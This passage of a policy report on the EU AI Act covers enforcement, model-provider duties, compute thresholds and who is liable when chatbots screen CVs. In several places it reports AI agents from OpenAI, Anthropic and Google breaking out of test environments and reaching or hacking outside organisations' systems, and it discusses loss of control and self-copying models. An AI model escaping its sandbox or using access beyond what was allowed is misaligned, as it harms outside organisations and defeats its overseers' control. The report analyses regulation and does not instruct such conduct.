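The AI Office can get information from sources other than providers. It has opened a tool for whistleblowers, and the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) lets companies that build on someone else's model report its provider. These companies may notice missing documentation before a regulator does, but they may hesitate to report a supplier they depend on.

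In October the AI Office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had broken out of test environments over the summer and hacked other organisations. The Office had found the documents that the companies disclosed voluntarily insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of technology, said the requests concerned "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". This account comes from Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Act can reach these American companies because it covers providers that place models on the EU market wherever they are based, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

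Citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing to open formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

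So neither company had received a fine by early December, and there is no sign that the AI Office had fined anyone else under the Act. Even if proceedings open soon, the Commission must present its findings and hear the companies before it can fine them. It may also have to defend its view that the Act covers the incidents, which some lawyers dispute.

### Are national authorities ready?

National enforcement is harder to follow. The first eight bans and most of the penalty rules have applied since 2025, so a national authority could already have fined a company for a prohibited practice, but it is unclear whether any has. Article 99 requires member states to report their fines to the Commission once a year, but unlike the rules for the AI Office, it does not require them to publish each decision.

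It is also uncertain how many of the 27 member states have working authorities. Many missed the 2025 deadline for designating them, but the 2026 amendment does not give the number.

A count of designated authorities would overstate readiness. An authority also needs staff who can examine AI systems, and its country must have adopted penalty rules, because Article 99 leaves these to national law. The AI Office cannot fill most of the gaps. If an employer buys an emotion-recognition system and uses it on workers, only the national authority can act against that employer under the Act. Governments have until December 2027 to prepare to supervise hiring and credit-scoring tools, but the ban on emotion recognition at work already applies.

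## Do risk tiers fit general-purpose AI?

The Commission's April 2021 proposal contained no rules for general-purpose models. It classified AI systems by intended purpose, which works for a credit-scoring tool but less well for a language model whose provider has no particular use in mind. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a commentary on the law, links the later addition of rules for these models to the rapid spread of generative AI.

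OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while Parliament and the Council were still working on the proposal. In June 2023 Parliament voted for binding duties on providers of "foundation models", then a common name for models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. Whatever the size of their models, providers would have had to reduce foreseeable risks, check their training data and register the models in an EU database.

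France, Germany and Italy opposed this in a joint paper in November 2023. They argued that the risk lies in how people apply AI rather than in the technology itself. They wanted model developers to regulate themselves through codes of conduct, at first without sanctions. Industrial policy probably played a part, since Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany were trying to catch up with American developers.

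In December 2023, the negotiators reached a compromise that imposed binding duties on all model providers, with heavier duties only for the most capable models. The Act therefore has a second set of tiers, based mainly on what a model can do.

### What model providers must do

The European Commission's *Article 53* gives the current text of the basic duties. Every provider of a general-purpose model must:

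- keep technical documentation on the model's training, testing and evaluation, and show it to the authorities on request;
- give companies that build the model into their own systems enough information to understand its capabilities and limits;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including for works whose owners have opted out of data mining;
- publish a summary of the content used for training.

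Open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless they pose systemic risk. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) interpret this exemption narrowly. A licence does not qualify if it allows only research use or requires a separate agreement above a certain number of users. The guidelines do not bind providers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

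As a rule of thumb, they also count a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication) and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, however much computation its training used.

A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original training. Few companies currently do that much training, so most firms that fine-tune a model have no duties as model providers.

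*Article 55* adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents to the AI Office and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attacks.

Since these duties are general, the Act provides for a code of practice with more specific measures. The code dates from July 2025 and covers transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Providers can use it to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists. However, the European Parliament and Council wrote in the 2026 amendment that such codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity", so the Commission can still find that a provider following the code has breached the Act. A provider that does not sign must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

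The amendment also removed the Commission's power to approve the code through an implementing act. The Commission now only publishes its assessment of whether the code is adequate.

### Is training compute a good measure of risk?

Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model poses systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities". The Act presumes that it has them if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. A common estimate of training compute is

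compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Parameters are the numerical values a model learns, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. The factor of 6 comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four to work out how to adjust the parameters.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute | Presumed systemic risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | No |
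| 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | Yes |

A model trained on 15 trillion tokens crosses the threshold at about 111 billion parameters. The provider of the larger model in the table should estimate its training compute before the main training run begins and notify the Commission within two weeks of making that estimate. The provider of the smaller model must keep counting compute, because later training adds to the total.

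Training compute does not directly measure how dangerous a model is. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and only that fraction counts in the formula. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 30 billion at a time would need about 2.7 × 10^24 operations to train on the same 15 trillion tokens. That is less than half the figure for the 70-billion-parameter model, although the trillion-parameter model may well be more capable. The threshold also excludes the computation a model uses when it answers, even though longer reasoning at that stage can improve its performance considerably.

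The European Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". In a recital that Mishcon de Reya reproduces, the legislators described it as only one of the relevant approximations. The Act therefore allows corrections in both directions.

A provider whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model is not among the most advanced, for example with benchmark results. The provider has the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the case. It cannot rely on the model's safeguards, because the Commission considers that a model with good safeguards still poses systemic risks. If the Commission accepts the argument, the provider must notify it again if the facts change substantially.

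The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. According to the Commission, the criteria include evaluations of the model's capabilities, its number of users and its access to tools. A designated provider can ask for a reassessment after six months.

The Commission can also change the threshold by delegated act, but the consolidated text of July 2026 still had the original figure. It is unclear how many models now exceed it, although Article 52 requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks training compute, had identified more than 30 models above the threshold by June 2025, and the number has almost certainly grown since.

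The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so the standard rises as models improve, while the compute threshold stays the same. A model that was among the most advanced in 2023 can still be above 10^25 FLOPs when it no longer is. Raising the threshold would remove such models from the tier, but the presumption would also no longer cover some new models that use compute more efficiently.

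Compute is still a sensible first filter because a provider can estimate it before there is a model to test, but it is a poor final test. Whether the tier contains the right models will depend on how willing the Commission is to designate small but capable ones.

### When a chatbot screens CVs

The second set of tiers does not solve the problem with intended purpose, because it covers models and not the systems built on them. Suppose an employer starts using a general chatbot to rank job applicants, as the CV-sorting tool does. From December 2027, this use must meet the high-risk requirements, and the responsibility could fall on either the chatbot's developer or the employer.

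Under the draft guidelines on high-risk systems, responsibility depends on whether the developer has consistently excluded high-risk uses. If it has not, the developer is responsible and the employer has only a deployer's duties. If it has, the employer becomes the provider by changing the system's purpose. According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, the developer then stops being the provider of that specific system.

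The employer must now run a risk-management process, write technical documentation and carry out a conformity assessment for software that somebody else built. The original provider normally has to help. Since the 2026 amendment, this expressly includes supplying documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving technical access for testing. But the provider does not have to help if it has clearly specified that its system "is not to be changed into a high-risk AI system".

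So the exclusion that moves the duties to the employer also removes the help the employer would need to fulfil them. Few employers could show that the training data of a model they have never examined are representative. In most cases, the only realistic way to comply will be to stop using the chatbot for this purpose or buy a dedicated tool.

The law firm DLA Piper (2026) argues that users of tools such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot define the intended purpose, because they determine the specific use, and so may take on the provider's duties. This fits poorly with the Act, which defines intended purpose as the use the provider intends. The firm's reading gives the right result when the provider has excluded the use, but it could mislead a developer whose advertising shows a chatbot sorting applications.

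Article 25 leaves other points unclear. Its fourth paragraph requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on information and technical access, with no exception for suppliers that have ruled out high-risk use. An employer might try to rely on this requirement, but it probably could not override the specific exception in the second paragraph. The article also does not settle whether a single prompt changes a system's intended purpose, or what happens if a recruiter pastes CVs into a chatbot against company policy. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

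The tiers can therefore handle a system with many purposes, in the sense that someone is always responsible. But who is responsible depends heavily on how the developer describes its product, and it can be the party least able to reduce the risk.

### Does the Act cover models still in testing?

Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reached the systems of outside organisations during tests in 2026. Some of these models were not on the market. Andrš (2026) writes in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that OpenAI's report on its July incident gave the broadest confirmed role to an "internal-only research model".

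The Act's text gives good grounds to think that it does not apply to such a model. Article 2(1)(a), which Osborne Clarke reproduces, covers providers that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, but for general-purpose models it mentions only placing on the market. Placing a model on the market means supplying it for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points to two further provisions. Article 3(63) defines general-purpose models to exclude those used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market, and Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before that point from the Act.

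The opposing case starts from recital 97, which treats a model as placed on the market when its provider builds it into the provider's own AI system and puts that system into service. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that this covers internal use at leading developers, because they typically run their models inside systems with tools and permissions.

The recital makes an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights in the EU. However, the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that models with systemic risk do not qualify for this exception. Andrš likewise warns companies not to assume that a model falls outside the Act because it is used only internally.

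Even this wider reading has limits. Apollo Research interprets Article 2(8) to mean that the Act starts to apply once a company deploys a system internally or externally, so a test before any deployment would remain outside the Act. Article 2(6) also exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. The argument for the wider reading depends heavily on recital 97, which is a serious difficulty because a recital can help interpret an article but cannot override its wording.

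The Commission told Soares that the duties on systemic risk apply throughout a model's lifecycle, "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Under its guidelines, everything the provider later develops from the same large pre-training run legally counts as the same model. The duties would therefore cover an unreleased version of a model that is already on sale. That reading seems reasonable because the duties expressly include risks from a model's development.

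The argument is weaker for a model from a new training run that the company never releases. If the company releases it later, the Commission can say the duties applied all along, but that is little use to an authority that needs to act during the test. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares there was no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to models in testing. Some of those powers, such as withdrawing a model from the market, would achieve little anyway for a model that was never on the market.

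The scope of the Act's incident reporting rules is also uncertain. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, conclude that OpenAI's July incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI disclosed the July incident to the AI Office, but Soares says OpenAI failed to file a required report on an earlier incident in May.

### Should the law regulate only uses?

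The argument that France, Germany and Italy made in 2023 still has some merit. Rules on uses put the strictest requirements where people could be harmed, and they spare developers the cost of documenting risks that may never arise.

Such an approach would miss problems like the one in the CV example. A company that builds on a model needs information that only the model's developer has, and without Article 53 a small customer would have to negotiate for it. The 2026 incidents are a stronger counterexample, because the models reached outside systems without any customer putting them to a high-risk use. A law that covered only the uses in Annex III would hardly have applied to those incidents.

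Critics also argue that model rules keep advanced AI out of Europe. *Europe Should Blame Itself for Its Mythos Exclusion*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, discusses Anthropic's Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities that the company first gave only to selected organisations. CEPA blames European regulation for Europe's lack of access, and notes that placing Mythos on the EU market would have exposed Anthropic to strict scrutiny. But it also blames Europe's lack of AI expertise and Washington's distrust of its allies, so the case is weak evidence of the effect of the Act alone.

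GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* found no publicly released model that a company delayed or withheld from the EU in the first five months of 2026, though some developers released models only to selected organisations. Meta had the highest rate of late or missing releases in the dataset. About 26% of its models reached the EU late or not at all, compared with 15% for the UK, which has no equivalent of the Act. The gap suggests that EU rules affect some companies' release decisions, but data protection law may explain part of it. Delays also became less common over time, which is evidence against the claim that the Act's rules for models are driving developers away. The evidence is weaker for the most powerful models, because a study of public releases cannot show why a company restricted access.

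### AI agents

AI agents are systems that pursue a goal over many steps, often using tools such as a web browser or an email account. The Act has no separate tier for them. They count as AI systems, so their tier depends on what they are used for. An agent that shortlists job applicants is high-risk, while one that books train tickets is subject to few duties.

The harder cases involve agents that choose their own intermediate steps. A manager might ask a general office agent to fill a vacancy, and the agent might decide to rank the applicants. Article 25 assumes that a person changes a system's purpose, but here nobody asked for a ranking. Under the draft guidelines, the developer would probably be responsible if this use was foreseeable and the developer had not consistently excluded it. If the developer had consistently excluded it, the employer might become the provider of a high-risk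 system without knowing it was using one.

The model rules address some of the wider risks. The recitals mention a model's autonomy and tool use, and models that copy themselves or train other models. The Commission told Soares that providers of advanced models must also assess potential loss of control. Andrš raises the related case of AI systems that create new versions of themselves without human involvement. That could happen entirely inside a company, where the dispute over unreleased models matters most.

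Gori sees a more basic mismatch. He describes the Act as product legislation, built around the moment when a product reaches the market or enters service, but an agent can affect the outside world before then. Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against the manufacturer's will. Gori also asks whether that argument should be enough for an AI developer, or whether regulators should examine what the developer did to prevent the escape.

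Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, is more concerned with remedies. He regards market restrictions as one of the Act's strongest tools, but notes that a provider can respond by shutting down one model and using another. He wants regulators to specify which safeguards they could require, possibly including limits on internet access until a developer has fixed the problem. Under Article 93, the Commission can already request measures to reduce a systemic risk, and such a limit seems to qualify. The developer of an agent still in testing could reply that the Act does not yet apply.
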